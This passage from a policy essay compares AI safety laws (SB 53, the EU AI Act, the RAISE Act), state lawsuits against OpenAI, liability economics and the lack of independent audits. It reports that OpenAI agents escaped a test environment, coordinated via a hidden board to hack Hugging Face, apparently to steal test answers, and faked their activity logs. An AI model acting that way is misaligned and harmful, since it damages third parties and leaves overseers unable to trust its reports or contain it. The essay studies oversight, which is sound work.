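SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), written in response to California's draft report, had asked for this kind of protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have imposed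 the punishment anyway.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this limit to late amendments that left out most people who work at AI companies. California's older whistleblower statute still protects an ordinary engineer who reports a violation of the law. But engineers outside the safety team, who may well be the first to notice something dangerous, are in a much weaker position if it is legal.

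### A hack that no one had to report

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

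The threshold is high because most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That sounds closer to what happened in July, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

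A legislature has reason not to demand a report on every software fault, and the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. But near misses are the most useful incidents to report, because nobody has died yet and there is still time to act. OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its proposed amendment would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

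The known enforcement so far consists of investigations. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September about incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had issued its own subpoena in August over the hack. At the hearing that month, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

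### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law and allows much larger fines. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to pose systemic risk. Providers of these models must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Following the code of practice is one way to show compliance. A company can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must still comply with the Act by other means.

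New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. The final version no longer includes the clause against releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's author had defended that clause by citing the tobacco industry. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | New York's RAISE Act |
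|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

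For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's penalty for one violation. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers only four months ago, so it's too early to know how it will use that power.

The American and European laws share a weakness in how they determine which models to cover. *Beyond Training* notes that their thresholds measure only the computing power used to train a model, not what it uses afterwards. A model that would normally need 10²⁶ operations of training to gain an ability might need only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts at each question or reason for longer, which would put it below both thresholds.

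A federal law could still override the state ones, and SB 53 expressly yields to any that does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. That month California's attorney general joined 23 others in opposing a separate attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override them, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Congress can cancel a state law, which an executive order can't do by itself. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft called the Great American AI Act, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

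### Is this AI's Big Tobacco moment?

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions, and coaches people to kill themselves or attack others. The states also blame OpenAI for the agents that hacked other companies, and say it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

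OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

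These suits follow much the same method as the tobacco suits. State attorneys general are suing over injuries to the public and over what a company told its customers, and they are seeking its files. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI in June on subjects including minors, user engagement and internal policies. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that she was acting for 42 states. The states have moved much faster this time. Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas Mississippi sued 44 years after Doll and Hill's study.

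The AI lawsuits also differ greatly from the tobacco suits. Nine states have sued OpenAI, compared with the 46 that joined the tobacco settlement. The tobacco suits also rested on decades of medical research. No comparable research yet shows how many deaths ChatGPT has caused or prevented, and suicide usually has several causes. But unlike cigarettes, chatbots leave a written record of what they told each person, which may make individual cases easier for courts to judge. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) adds that courts have refused to apply to chatbots the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

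Social media may be a better guide to how the suits will end. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling claims from nearly every state. The new protections bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement with OpenAI would also leave its rivals unbound, so OpenAI's request for rules that cover everyone is reasonable, even though it serves the company's interests.

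### Why lawsuits work poorly for a single catastrophe

Lawsuits can control a harm that happens often. Suppose a chatbot injures 1,000 people a year and courts award each of them $1 million. The company would owe $1 billion a year, starting almost immediately, so it would have a clear reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would prevent half the injuries. Every case also produces evidence that helps the next court.

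Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on removing the risk, although society would gain five times that amount. The company also has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and its managers would probably take that record as proof that they had been careful. If a disaster does happen, money can't compensate the dead, and the evidence of what went wrong may be gone.

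Arnold and colleagues nevertheless argue that liability suits uncertain conditions. Unlike a regulator, a court doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions a company should take, and the company has a reason to look for the best ones itself. They recommend insurance as a complement. Insurers charge premiums before any accident happens, which would give a company a reason to be careful even in a year without one. But insurers normally set premiums from past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Insurers also limit how much they will pay, so most of the $1 trillion would remain uninsured.

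Suits over misleading statements avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on a disaster. If the October complaints succeed on OpenAI's claims about safety testing, the company will be liable for those claims even if its agents never do anything worse than hack Hugging Face. SB 53's ban on misleading statements works the same way. Both give a company a strong reason to describe its risks accurately, but a much weaker one to reduce them.

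### The missing outside check

These laws fill several gaps in the voluntary commitments. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework, ignores the one it has published, or misleads the public about its risks. But the public still gets little independent evidence under these laws that what the developer publishes is true.

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

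The investigation of the Hugging Face hack showed that a developer can limit an outside review when the review is voluntary. OpenAI gave access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who published an alarming report. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener wrote the bill, so he isn't impartial, but an auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the activity in May.

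Europe goes somewhat further. Companies that sign the safety part of the code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

California has begun to build a supply of such evaluators. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to order an emergency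 shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The baseline standards may matter as much as the auditors. Without them, an auditor could check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. Responsible Care's auditors likewise checked procedures, and they had no measurable effect on emissions. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether any of these recommendations become law.
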